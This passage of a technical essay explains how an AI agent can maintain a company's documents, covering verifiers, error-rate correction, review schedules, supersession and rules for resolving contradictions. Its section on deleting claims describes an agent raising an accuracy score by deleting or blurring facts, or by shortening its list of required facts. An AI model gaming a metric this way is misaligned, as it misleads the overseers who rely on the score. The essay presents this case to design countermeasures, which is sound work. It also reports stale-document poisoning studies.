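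Asking a language model to list inconsistencies didn't work well. The model that Xu and colleagues used flagged at least 90% of the functions when given ordinary prompts, often because the documentation left out details of the code, even though good documentation leaves out most details. Their tool, DocPrism, makes the model sort its findings into contradictions, unfulfilled promises and omissions, then discards the omissions. It flagged 17% of the functions, and 63% of those flags were right. Each flag took a person 5 to 15 minutes to check, so all 337 flagged functions would take roughly 28 to 84 hours.

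Running the code gives stronger evidence than reading it. *CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to turn documentation into tests. If the existing code fails a test, either the documentation and code disagree or the model wrote a bad test. To tell these apart, the model also writes new code from the documentation alone. The tool reports a problem only if the new code passes a test that the existing code failed and also passes every test that the existing code passed.

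Because of this caution, CASCADE found only 21% of the known inconsistencies. When half of the descriptions in the test set were wrong, 88% of its reports were correct, but when 10% were wrong, the figure fell to 39%. The tool worked equally well both times, but the second test had more descriptions that were correct and could trigger a false alarm. A vendor's claim that most of its tool's flags are right therefore means little unless the vendor also reports the share of errors in its test set.

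Neither tool can decide which side to correct. Kiecker and colleagues reported 13 problems to the maintainers of real projects, who fixed 10 of them, and in several cases the code was at fault. One function was documented as returning random whole numbers across a very large range but crashed near the top of it. An agent that changed the documentation to match would have recorded the bug as intended behaviour. Similarly, if the example firm approved a €45 meal allowance but its payment software still pays €40, the software correctly shows what staff receive but not what they are owed.

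### What if there is no system of record?

No database can confirm that supplier A was a better choice than supplier B. The same applies to the reasons for a design, lessons from a project, risk assessments and most advice.

The agent can still check parts of such documents. Suppose a page says that the firm chose supplier A because supplier B answered support requests too slowly. The ticket system can show how quickly B responded, and the minutes can show whether the purchasing committee made the choice and gave that reason. The agent can also ask someone on the committee whether the page describes the decision fairly. It should record these results specifically, for example as "minutes confirm the reason given", because a general "verified" label would suggest that someone had confirmed the judgement.

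As with other historical records, the agent should leave the stated reason unchanged even if supplier B now answers quickly. Rewriting it would make the page a less accurate account of the decision.

Procedures need a different check, because every server name in the data-centre recovery procedure may match the settings even though the steps are in the wrong order. Someone has to carry out the procedure, at least in a rehearsal, to find out whether it works.

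### Estimating the error rate from a sample

At 30 claims per document, the example firm has 300,000 claims, too many to check by hand. Suppose it draws 2,000 at random and the verifier flags 240, or 12%, as errors. The true error rate could be higher or lower, because the verifier misses some errors and flags some correct claims.

To correct the figure, the firm needs to know the verifier's sensitivity, which is the share of wrong claims it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of correct claims it passes. Suppose staff check another 600 claims by hand and find that 200 are wrong and 400 are correct. The verifier flags 160 of the wrong ones and passes 380 of the correct ones, so its sensitivity is 0.80 and its specificity is 0.95.

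Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

error rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the example firm, this gives (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or about 9.3%. About 187 of the 2,000 claims are wrong. The verifier catches about 149 of these, misses 37, and flags 91 correct claims. About 62% of its flags are right, close to the figure for DocPrism.

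The estimate is uncertain because both samples are limited. If p is the flag rate among n sampled claims, e the corrected error rate, Se the sensitivity measured on m₁ wrong claims, and Sp the specificity measured on m₀ correct claims, the variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − e)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + e² · Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

The square root of this is about 1.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6.1% to 12.6%. With Lee and colleagues' adjustment for small samples, the interval is 5.8% to 12.5%.

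Most of the variance comes from the second term, which reflects uncertainty in specificity. Running the verifier on an unlimited number of claims would narrow the margin from ±3.3 points to ±2.7. Hand-checking another 400 correct claims would narrow it by about the same amount.

This calculation treats the claims as independent, but claims from the same neglected page tend to be wrong together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles a similar problem by repeatedly redrawing whole papers from its sample and recalculating the result each time. The example firm could do the same with whole documents, which would probably give a wider interval.

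If the firm only wants to know its error rate once, it may not need the verifier. Hand-checking 600 random claims would give a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points, narrower than the verifier's. At an error rate of 9.3%, those 600 would include only about 56 wrong claims, too few to measure the verifier's sensitivity well, so the firm would have to collect more from past corrections or plant errors. The verifier is worth this effort if the firm uses it repeatedly and wants to know which claims are wrong.

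Using the verifier repeatedly adds a new risk, because its sensitivity may change with the text. Suppose the agent rewrites the pages without fixing any errors, and its fluent style lowers the verifier's sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.50. The flag rate falls to 9.2%. If the firm still assumes a sensitivity of 0.80, it will calculate an error rate of 5.6% and wrongly conclude that the agent improved accuracy.

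Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar failure with real data. He compared two models' answers to biology questions, using an LLM judge that graded one model's answers much more accurately than the other's. When he applied the same correction to both, the estimate favoured the wrong model with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's reliability separately for each model, and a company should likewise measure it separately for the original pages and the agent's rewrites.

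A verifier that misses most errors can make a poor knowledge base look excellent. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that an LLM judge detected only about a fifth of the defect patterns in the work of AI agents handling transactions. With such a judge, a flag rate near zero gives almost no information about the true defect rate.

### Sampling by harm

A random sample is as likely to include a trivial claim as an important one. Suppose 200 of the example firm's 10,000 documents are critical, meaning that an error in one would have serious consequences, and that they contain the average number of claims per document. A random sample of 2,000 claims would include only about 40 from critical documents, and quite possibly none from the recovery procedure.

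The firm could instead sample 1,000 claims from the critical documents and 1,000 from the rest. If the corrected error rates are 5% and 9.4%, the firm must weight them by each group's share of all claims to get the overall rate: 0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 9.4% = 9.3%. A simple average of the two rates would give 7.2%.

The error rate still doesn't show which documents carry the most risk. If an error in a critical document does 100 times as much damage as one elsewhere, the critical documents account for just over half of the expected harm, even though they contain only 2% of the claims and have a lower error rate. The firm has to judge whether 100 is the right factor.

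### Deleting claims to raise the score

Accuracy scores have a serious weakness as a target, because an agent can raise them by removing information. The usual score is the share of extracted claims that are supported, as *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) describes for one method. An agent can raise it by correcting a false claim, but also by deleting the claim or making it too vague to check. For example, if the agent replaces "connect to port 443" with "use the appropriate port", the claim is no longer counted.

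Checks against a system of record also miss deleted content. DocPrism is designed to ignore omissions, so an agent could remove a flag by deleting the sentence that caused it. CASCADE can't generate a test for behaviour that the documentation no longer describes.

The remedy is to also measure coverage, the share of required facts that the document states correctly. If the VPN guide should contain 20 facts, and the current version gets 17 right and 3 wrong, its coverage is 85%.

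| Version of the guide | Checkable claims | Correct claims | Accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 20 | 17 | 85% | 85% |
| Wrong claims deleted | 17 | 17 | 100% | 85% |
| Most details made vague | 5 | 5 | 100% | 25% |
| Wrong claims corrected | 20 | 20 | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy alone can't distinguish the last three versions. Coverage shows that the vague guide is far worse than the one it replaced, and that deleting the wrong claims didn't make the guide more complete.

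Verifiers need a similar second measure, because a verifier that extracts only the easy claims can look accurate. Zheng and colleagues therefore also score how well each verifier's list of claims matches a reference list. FActScore got 59 out of 100 on one test set and 31 on the other, apparently because it split the text into too many small or repeated claims.

Coverage depends on who writes the list of required facts. The list should name each fact, such as "the login server's address", without giving its value, so that the agent gets credit for correcting a value that is wrong. The agent can draft the list from the existing guide, but the document owner should approve it and any later removals, because the agent could otherwise raise its coverage by shortening the list. A list drawn only from the existing guide will also omit any step the guide lacks. The owner can find some of those gaps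 by watching a new employee try to connect.

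## How can one tell that a document is out of date?

A check shows only that a claim is true on that day, so to keep 10,000 documents up to date, a curation agent has to decide which ones to recheck and when.

A document's age is weak evidence that it is out of date. *NuggetIndex* (2026) points out that a document from 2018 may state a fact that stays true until 2022, while one published in 2023 may describe events of 2020. Edit dates are no more reliable. The time since the last full check is a better guide, but it means little unless one knows how often the facts change.

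### Dates of writing and dates of validity

Suppose the example firm decides in November to raise its meal allowance on 1 January. The page with the new allowance has the latest edit date, but the old page is correct for the rest of the year. The agent therefore needs to know the period during which each rule applies. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes a store that records when each fact became valid, when it stopped being valid and which fact replaced it. Ordinary searches return only current facts, but the old ones remain available for questions about the past.

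Without such fields, a retriever has little information for telling which version of a document is current. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that if a policy changes from "30 days" to "60 days", both versions match a reader's question almost equally well. It cites VersionRAG, an earlier system that tracks document versions, which answered 90% of a set of test questions correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary RAG.

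An outdated passage can lead a language model to give a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise get right. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases from medicine, law, software and platform rules in which official guidance had changed. They tested each model only on questions it had answered correctly without help, this time giving it one outdated passage. In a test on about 50 questions per model, a Llama model got 30% of these questions wrong after reading the passage, and a Qwen model got 37% wrong. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Stronger models also make these errors, and one outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers from GPT-5.5.

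Outdated documents would probably mislead a company's assistant more often than these figures suggest. The models in the test had already learned the right answer in training, but no model learns the example firm's meal allowance that way. If the retriever supplies only the old policy, the assistant has nothing to check it against.

Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether dates help. In 50 cases, they showed four models the same passage twice and changed only the date of the question, so that the passage was valid the first time and obsolete the second. The models seldom changed their answers. When the prompt also stated when the old guidance stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model in 47 or 50, depending on the format. The smaller models improved less. A curation agent therefore helps an AI reader more by adding "valid until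 31 December" to the old allowance than by only keeping the edit dates accurate.

Favouring newer passages in search helps a little. A date-aware reranker cut the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate. The benefit was small without dates, and wrong dates could move the outdated passage up the ranking. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) adds that sorting by recency can sacrifice relevance, and that a model told to prefer recent statements can still pick the wrong value.

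Validity dates are also hard to find in many documents. Regulations often state when they take effect, but *TimelyRAG* (2026) notes that such signals are scarcer in documents without that convention. Most of a company's guides and project pages don't follow it, so someone has to go back and check whether they are still valid.

### Review by calendar

The simplest plan is to check every document at fixed intervals. Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, calculated how up to date such a schedule keeps a collection. They were studying how search engines should refresh their stored copies of web pages, but the same mathematics applies to documents that describe changing facts.

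Suppose the facts change at random, on average L times a year, and a reviewer fully corrects the document f times a year at regular intervals. The chance that no fact has changed t years after a review is e^(−Lt). Averaging this over the 1/f years until the next review gives the expected share of time that the document is fresh:

freshness = (1 − e^(−L/f)) / (L/f)

For the VPN guide, L is 4.

| Review of the VPN guide | Reviews a year | Expected freshness |
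|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 1 | 25% |
| Quarterly | 4 | 63% |
| Monthly | 12 | 85% |
| Weekly | 52 | 96% |

Quarterly review keeps the guide current only 63% of the time, even though there are as many reviews as changes. Some quarters have two changes and others none, and each change leaves the guide out of date until the next review. Regular spacing also matters. Four reviews a year at random times, such as when a reader complains, would keep the guide current 50% of the time.

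The formula assumes that every review finds and fixes every error. If a quarterly review detects an outdated guide only 80% of the time, expected freshness falls from 63% to about 55%.

It also assumes that changes arrive at random. Cho and Garcia-Molina tested this by visiting about 720,000 web pages every day for four months in 1999, and the gaps between changes fitted the assumption well. Changes to company facts are often less random. Tax rates change on known dates, and a software release can make 50 pages wrong in one afternoon. In such cases, one review on the right day is more useful than several spread over the year.

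### Review triggered by events

A closed IT ticket is one of several events that can start a review. A software release should prompt a check of the pages that describe the software, and a new rule should prompt a check of every page that repeats the old one, ideally before the rule takes effect. A document owner's departure doesn't change the facts, but it removes the person most likely to notice the next change, so the document needs a new owner as well as a check.

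Suppose the agent learns of three of the VPN guide's four yearly changes, on average, from the IT team's tickets, and checks the whole guide as soon as each ticket closes. Under the same assumptions as before, these three reviews keep the guide fresh about 75% of the time, which is better than four calendar reviews would achieve. If the agent also checks the guide whenever three months pass without a review, freshness rises to about 90% with fewer than six reviews a year, compared with the roughly 19 it would take using a calendar alone.

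Detecting outdated documents depends on reliable signals that something has changed. In *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals*, Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2025) measured the signals that websites send to search engines through sitemaps, which are files that list a site's pages and can announce updates. For sites that an earlier study had treated as having perfect signals, less than 20% of the signals accompanied a real change, and less than half of the real changes came with a signal. Part of the problem is that people disagree about whether edits such as a corrected typo or a new advertisement count as changes.

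With triggers that poor, the VPN guide would get about ten alerts a year, eight of them false, and two of its four changes would trigger no alert. Checking the guide after every alert would keep it fresh 83% of the time, compared with 82% for ten evenly spaced reviews a year without any alerts.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues combine the calendar and the signals in one estimate:

chance that the page is fresh = e^(−aτ) · qⁿ

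Here a is the rate of unannounced changes, τ is the time since the last check, q is the share of signals that are false alarms, and n is the number of signals since that check. For the VPN guide with poor triggers, a is 2 and q is 0.8. Three months after a check, the estimate is 61% with no alerts and 49% after one. The agent can review each page when its estimate falls below a threshold, so unreliable alerts bring the next review forward only slightly.

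### Which pages should the agent check first?

Cho and Garcia-Molina found that checking every page equally often always keeps average freshness at least as high as checking faster-changing pages more often. The best policy can ignore the fastest-changing pages altogether.

Their example has five pages that change between one and five times a day, and a budget of five checks a day. The last row of the table applies the same method to a case where the fifth page matters twice as much as each of the others.

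| Changes a day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best checks a day for average freshness | 1.15 | 1.36 | 1.35 | 1.14 | 0 |
| Best checks a day to limit how long pages stay wrong | 0.84 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.09 |
| Best checks a day if freshness of the fifth page counts double | 0.96 | 1.07 | 0.92 | 0 | 2.06 |

The fifth page gets no checks in the first row because a correction there is soon outdated, while the same effort keeps a slower page right for longer. An agent rewarded for average freshness would therefore learn to abandon pages that change quickly. The second row instead uses the average time that pages have been out of date. This figure grows without limit if any page is abandoned, so every page gets some checks.

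*Tractable near-optimal policies for crawling* (Azar, Horvitz and colleagues, 2018) solves the problem with a separate weight for each page. The best schedule leaves a page unchecked only if its weight divided by its rate of change falls below a threshold that depends on the budget. A company can use the expected harm from an outdated page as the weight. Doubling the weight of the fifth page raises its checks from none to about two a day.

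The weight must reflect the harm an outdated page could cause, not just how many people read it, or the data-centre recovery procedure will be among the first pages to go unchecked. Even good weights don't protect every page, since doubling the fifth page's weight means the fourth gets no checks. A company should therefore set a minimum review rate for any document it must not neglect. Unlike a search engine, it can also change the documents themselves. If the VPN server's address changes too often to keep up with, the guide can link to the live network settings instead of repeating the address.

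### When the list of replacements has gaps

Some documents go out of date in one step, when a later document replaces them, which is called supersession. A company may keep a list of which document replaced which. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested what happens when an LLM judge relies on such a list with an entry missing.

They used 48 replacements from the official index of internet standards. For each one they wrote answers to a question of the form "As of this date, which document specifies this protocol?" There were four kinds of answer:

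- A fault cites the old standard after its replacement.
- A control cites the new standard and is correct.
- A date control cites the old standard on a date before the new one existed, so it is also correct.
- A decoy cites an older standard that a newer one updates but does not replace. It is correct too.

Date controls show whether a judge rejects documents just because they are old, and decoys show whether it rejects them just because a newer document on the subject exists. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 faults but also rejected 43 of the 48 correct date controls. The four judges in the main test passed nearly all of the date controls.

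Shah and colleagues counted a fault as caught only if the judge's stated reason was that the cited standard had been replaced. They counted a false alarm about currency only if the judge wrongly labelled the cited standard as replaced or not yet published. These rules matter because judges flag documents for many reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro, given only the texts, flagged 22 of the 48 controls, but never over whether the standard was current.

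The judges saw both standards' titles, dates and abstracts, without the sentences that announced the replacement. When they also saw a correct line from the list, they caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults, as a simple lookup would. Shah and colleagues then removed half the replacements from the list, so that 24 old standards appeared to be in force. The table shows how many of those 24 faults each judge caught for each way the prompt presented the incomplete list.

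| Judge | Texts only | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | "Unverified note" | Warning that the list has gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete list than with no list, and nearly all the missed faults passed without comment. The literally true wording "no replacement recorded" barely helped. When Shah and colleagues removed a second random set of 24 replacements, half of which were also in the first set, all four judges again caught fewer faults with the list than without it.

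The reply form's lack of an option for reporting conflicts between the list and the texts partly explains why the judges did not report the faults. When given that option, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 faults, and each of the other judges used it at most three times.

Calling the list unverified or warning about its gaps restored most of the catches for three judges, although Claude's improvement was too small to be statistically reliable. Doing so also brought back the false alarms. The next table shows how many of the 48 decoys each judge wrongly labeled as replaced.

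| Judge | Texts only | "In force" | "Unverified note" | Warning that the list has gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The list was right about every decoy, so a judge that weighed the list against the texts had no reason to flag more decoys after a warning. Shah and colleagues infer that the judges mostly switched from trusting the list to trusting the texts.

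The evidence comes from one well-kept collection, short abstracts and 36 different missing replacements. It may overstate how well the judges can work from the texts, because new internet standards often repeat the title and much of the abstract of the old ones. When the titles differed, Claude caught only 7 of 15 faults from the texts, and Gemma caught 2 of 15. A company's new document may likewise look nothing like the one it replaces, as when "Travel rules 2026" replaces an "Expenses policy".

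A curation agent may treat an empty "replaced by" field as proof that a document is current, even though the field may be empty only because nobody filled it in. The field should have a separate value for "unknown", and the agent should compare the texts before it looks at the metadata. On these figures, a lookup in the incomplete list plus a separate text check by Gemini would have caught 47 of the 48 faults, with false alarms on 6 of the 48 decoys.

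Those false alarms would matter more in a real repository, where most older documents have not been replaced. Suppose the example firm has 1,000 older documents that each have a newer one on the same subject, and 100 of them have actually been replaced. At the rates it showed when judging from the texts alone, Gemini would correctly flag about 90 of the replaced documents but also flag 112 that are still in force. A person should therefore confirm each flag before the agent archives anything.

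### Do agents look for changes without being asked?

A text check helps only if the agent runs one. *BLINDTOCHANGE* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested whether agents with web search look for recent changes that a request doesn't mention. In one example, the Bayeux Tapestry Museum is closed until October 2027. Gemini 3.1 Pro found that it was closed when asked whether it was open, but recommended spending an afternoon there when asked for a travel plan for Normandy.

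The full test covers people who died or left office between February and June 2026, after the eight models' reported training cutoffs. A direct question asks whether the person is alive or still in office. An indirect question asks for suggestions, such as veteran computer scientists who could write a foreword. The agent fails if it suggests the person who has died or left office. Phukan and colleagues kept an indirect question only if the model, without search, had recommended that person all three times it was asked. The results therefore measure how well agents correct a belief they already hold, and don't indicate how often agents give outdated advice in general.

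With the model developers' own search tools and high reasoning effort, the median accuracy gap between direct and indirect questions was 27.5 percentage points for deaths and 15.0 for people who had left office. At low effort, the gaps were 40.5 and 18.7 points. The agents usually failed because they did not look for the news. In a common test set-up that logged every search, 13 of 15 configurations had at least 75% of their failures on deaths come from agents that never ran a search that could have revealed the death. Claude Opus 4.7 ran no search for 23% of the questions about deaths, even at high effort.

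More reasoning effort helped mainly because it led agents to search. In the common set-up, GPT-5.4's accuracy on the indirect questions about deaths rose from 35.5% to 94.5%, while Kimi K2.6 stayed at 78.5%.

None of these tasks involved maintaining documents, but the same risk applies there. An agent asked to make the VPN guide clearer may improve the steps but keep the old server address, because nothing in the request indicates that the server has changed. The instruction should require the agent to list and check the facts the guide relies on before editing it. Phukan and colleagues expect such a prompt to help but did not test one, and they warn that checking every assumption soon takes a lot of resources.

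Checking only the facts that change often would take less work, but it would miss rare changes with large consequences. Phukan and colleagues recommend weighing how likely an assumption is to be outdated against how much depends on it, much as Azar and colleagues' weights do for whole pages. The VPN guide's most important assumption, that staff still use this VPN, may not appear in its text. If the firm moves to another system, every setting in the guide could still match the old server until someone switches that server off.

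## Which document should prevail when two contradict each other?

Two documents may disagree because a newer version has replaced one of them, or for other reasons. A curation agent has to find the disagreement before it can decide which document should prevail, and finding it is difficult in a large repository.

### Finding contradictions

Comparing every document with every other, the obvious method, is expensive for a large repository. A set of n documents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the example firm's 10,000 documents form about 50 million pairs, and its 300,000 claims form about 45 billion. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small language model cost $34 to compare 5,000 pairs of passages. At that price, comparing every pair of documents once would cost the firm about $340,000. A cheaper model would lower the cost, but doubling the number of documents roughly quadruples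 the number of pairs.

Comparing documents in pairs can also miss contradictions that involve three texts. For example, one Wikipedia article dated the first decipherable Egyptian sentence to the 28th century BC. A second article placed that sentence on a seal from a particular tomb, and a third dated the writing on the seal to about 2690 BC, which is in the 27th century.

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes CLAIRE, a system that takes one claim at a time and searches for passages that might contradict it. A language model reads the results and decides what to search for next, for up to 10 steps. It can also ask for an explanation of an unfamiliar term or check whether two passages refer to the same person. It then scores the claim from 0 to 1 on how likely it is to conflict with something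 else in the corpus. The work grows with the number of claims rather than the number of possible pairs. However, CLAIRE will miss a contradiction if its searches never reach the right passage.

Semnani and colleagues used CLAIRE to check 700 random Wikipedia claims for contradictions. It flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of them, or 3.3% of the 700, contradicted another statement in Wikipedia. That rate (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%) is probably an underestimate, because CLAIRE may have missed some contradictions.

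A company's documents could have a very different rate. If the example firm's rate were the same, CLAIRE would flag about 18,900 claims, and nearly half of the flags would be false alarms. Annotators hired by Semnani and colleagues took 6.5 minutes to judge each claim, even with CLAIRE's evidence. At that speed, the firm would need about 2,000 hours to review its flags.

CLAIRE did help people who were already looking for contradictions. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors spent half an hour on one article with CLAIRE and half an hour on another with any other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE. The study was small. The researchers also chose articles they knew contained several contradictions, so the study doesn't show how much time editors would lose to false alarms on pages without any.

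Semnani and colleagues also built WikiCollide, a test set of 955 human-labelled claims, 331 of them contradictory. Given one contradictory and one consistent claim at random, CLAIRE scores the contradictory one higher about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simpler system that searched once and judged once scored 73%, so the repeated searching added little. These results come from using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and newer models may do better. The test may also overstate the accuracy of such systems, because the annotators worked from evidence that CLAIRE had found.

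### Five kinds of apparent contradiction

Many of CLAIRE's false alarms came from missing context. It compared figures from different years, treated a rounded number as a conflict, and confused people who shared a name. The same problems occur in company documents, so a curation agent that treats every disagreement as an error will damage correct pages. The table shows each kind of apparent contradiction at the example firm.

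| Kind | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Real error | The VPN guide says port 434, the network settings say 443 | Correct the guide from the system of record |
| Change over time | The meal allowance was €40 until December and €45 from January | Keep both, with dates of validity |
| Different scope | A product has a two-year warranty in one country and one year in another | Keep both, and name the country in each |
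| Different authority | A team page allows business-class flights, the approved policy forbids them | Apply the policy and ask the page's owner to change it |
| Difference of opinion | Two engineers prefer different databases | Keep both, with names and reasons |

One document must prevail over the other only when the contradiction comes from an error or a conflict of authority. In other cases, the agent should add the missing date, scope or name.

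The company may already have specified which source has authority. *Era by Eon* (2026), a test for company agents, includes a sale that appears in two customer databases with different amounts. A field in the records identifies the system of record, and the agent has to notice it.

Wang and colleagues tested whether sorting conflicts by kind improves an assistant's answers. Their system, ConflictRAG, ranks the sources in a factual conflict, prefers the latest source when the facts have changed, and presents every view when the sources differ in opinion. It answered 71.4% of 500 test questions correctly, compared with 63.5% when the researchers removed the sorting step and treated every conflict as factual. The system identified the kind of conflict correctly only 74.3% of the time and was least accurate on differences of opinion. GPT-4o had inserted the conflicts into the test questions,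 and natural ones may be harder to sort.

ConflictRAG has no category for differences in scope. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) reproduces a prompt by Cattan and colleagues that has a category close to this, "complementary information", for answers that differ but can all be correct. For example, whether public transport is faster than driving depends on the city. An agent without such a category is likely to mistake a valid regional rule for an error.

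### Higher, later or more specific?

Lawyers have three traditional maxims for conflicting rules. *Lex superior* holds that the higher-ranking rule prevails, *lex posterior* that the later one does, and *lex specialis* that the more specific one does. All three are sensible, but they can give different answers.

Suppose an employee in Zurich asks what the firm pays for meals, and the agent finds three documents:

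- The approved expenses policy, now two years old, sets €45 for all staff.
- A regional exception, three years old, sets €60 for Switzerland.
- A chat message that a finance manager sent last week gives the allowance as €50.

The latest document gives €50, the highest gives €45 and the most specific gives €60.

The agent should first check which documents can set the rule. A chat message can't amend an approved policy, even if its author has the power to sign an amendment, so the €50 figure in the message is not in force. The message is still good evidence that a change is coming, so the agent should ask the finance manager about it.

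The agent should then check whether the firm allows regional offices to set their own rates. If it does, the exception stands, and the answer is €60 in Zurich and €45 elsewhere. The policy is newer than the exception, but lawyers generally don't read a later general rule as cancelling an earlier specific one unless it does so clearly. If the regional office never had the power to set a rate, €45 applies in Zurich too. The agent should use dates to choose between documents only when they have the same authority and scope.

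A program can apply a fixed order of precedence, but the order has to be chosen carefully. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for the rules that govern a company's AI systems, compares priority first, then effect (a rule that denies an action beats one that allows it), then specificity, and finally version. It makes sense to consider dates last, but if someone gives the expenses policy a higher priority than the Swiss exception, the program will choose €45 without comparing their scope.

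Voting works less well. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes a system that gives each document a starting level of trust, with 0.90 for a policy, 0.75 for a wiki page, 0.50 for an email and 0.30 for a chat message. It settles contradictions by a majority vote of recency, authority and user feedback. The chat message beats the expenses policy on recency, and it may well win on feedback too because staff prefer €50 to €45. If it wins both, it beats the approved policy by two votes to one. The paper defends the vote because the three criteria are rarely all wrong at once, but the vote picks the wrong document whenever two of them are wrong.

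The same system halves a document's trust every 30 days by default. After 48 days without any views or feedback, an approved policy would be trusted less than a new chat message.

### Why search misses the document that prevails

These rules help only if the agent has found all the relevant documents. Bacellar (2026), in *Controlling Authority Retrieval*, argues that ordinary search often misses the document in force because that document may look less relevant than the one it replaced.

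In his main example, an engineer asks whether a security flaw in lodash, a widely used software package, is still unpatched. The closest match is the original warning, which uses the same words and reports that no fix exists. The note announcing the fix mentions a release and a version number, and it ranks 420th of 2,300 documents by similarity to the question.

Controlling authority retrieval means searching for the document in force, however little it resembles the question. It has three steps:

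1. Search as usual to get a set of relevant documents, A.
2. Add every document that replaces one of them, directly or through a chain of replacements. Bacellar calls the result the closure, cl(A).
3. Keep only the documents that nothing else replaces. This is the frontier, front(cl(A)).

A better relevance score can't substitute for the second step, because how closely two documents match the question doesn't determine whether one replaces the other. In one family of search models, the smallest version found the fix in 26% of cases, while the version with ten times as many parameters found it in 21%.

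Bacellar tested three public collections. The table shows how often the top five results included the document that he counted as being in force.

| Collection | Similarity search | Keyword search | Search plus replacement links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 159 security warnings and their fixes | 27% | 14% | 98% |
| 122 overruled US Supreme Court decisions | 17% | 89% | 93% |
| 500 drug labels and recall notices | 6% | 0.4% | 77% |

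Keyword search did well on the court decisions because a court that overrules an earlier case cites it by name. A company can get the same benefit with little effort by requiring each new document to list the ones it replaces.

The high scores in the last column depend on an index that already connected each warning to its fix. None of the 159 release notes contained the warning's identification number, so the system could not have made the connection from their text. The results show how useful complete links are, but not how a company would create them. If some links are missing, an old document will again appear to be in force, as it did in the test with replaced internet standards.

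A drug recall often covers particular batches and leaves the drug's approval in place, so a recall notice doesn't necessarily replace the label. A curation agent that learned from such cases that later notices override earlier documents might withdraw a whole policy because of a notice about one office.

### Scoring the sources

Sometimes no link or rule of precedence settles the matter. For factual conflicts, ConflictRAG then asks a language model to rate each source from 0 to 1 on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the other sources. The weight of criterion j is

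wⱼ = (1 − Eⱼ) / Σₖ(1 − Eₖ), where Eⱼ = −(1/ln m) Σᵢ pᵢⱼ ln pᵢⱼ

Here m is the number of sources, and pᵢⱼ is source i's share of all the points given for criterion j. If every source gets the same rating on criterion j, Eⱼ is 1 and the criterion has no weight. The more the ratings differ, the more weight it gets. The system then ranks each source by D⁻/(D⁺ + D⁻), where D⁺ is its distance from an ideal source with the best rating on every criterion, and D⁻ is its distance from a source with the worst.

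This method weights a criterion by how much sources differ on it, not by how much it matters. Suppose the expenses policy scores 0.9 for authority and 0.1 for recency, while the chat message scores 0.3 and 1.0. If the firm calculates the weights from these two documents and two criteria alone, recency gets 0.75 and authority 0.25. The chat message then scores about 0.8 overall and the approved policy about 0.2.

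In Wang and colleagues' tests, authority had the largest weight, at 0.31, followed by recency at 0.25. The method picked the source that people considered right in 82.7% of 200 factual conflicts, compared with 78.3% when a language model chose directly. The remaining errors are more serious for a curation agent than for an assistant answering a single question, because the agent may edit or archive the right source and leave every later reader with the wrong one.

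The consistency rating is particularly risky because it rewards agreement with the majority. Wang and colleagues warn that the majority may be wrong, and removing this criterion lowered their accuracy by only 2.1 percentage points. Just after a rule changes, pages that repeat the old rule may outnumber those that state the new one, so the agent should count all copies of one source as a single source.

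Stronger models also struggle with conflicts between workplace records. *MMEnterprise-Bench* includes 212 questions about conflicts across sources and 212 about changes over time. The table shows the best score among ten models.

| Records given to the model | Conflicts across sources | Changes over time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.3% | 33.5% |
| 50 | 55.2% | 56.1% |

Poor retrieval explains part of this. Across the whole test, the search found only 41% of the necessary records when it returned 10 results and 57% when it returned 50. A curation agent that can keep searching should do better than a model given one fixed set of results.

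Some errors remained even when the answer was available. In one project, the team moved a deadline from 1 September to 2 September, and both dates stayed in the conversation. The model correctly gave the current deadline, but when asked for the previous one, it gave the new date again. A curation agent that makes this mistake could record a new rule as the one that applied before the change.

### When should the agent ask a person?

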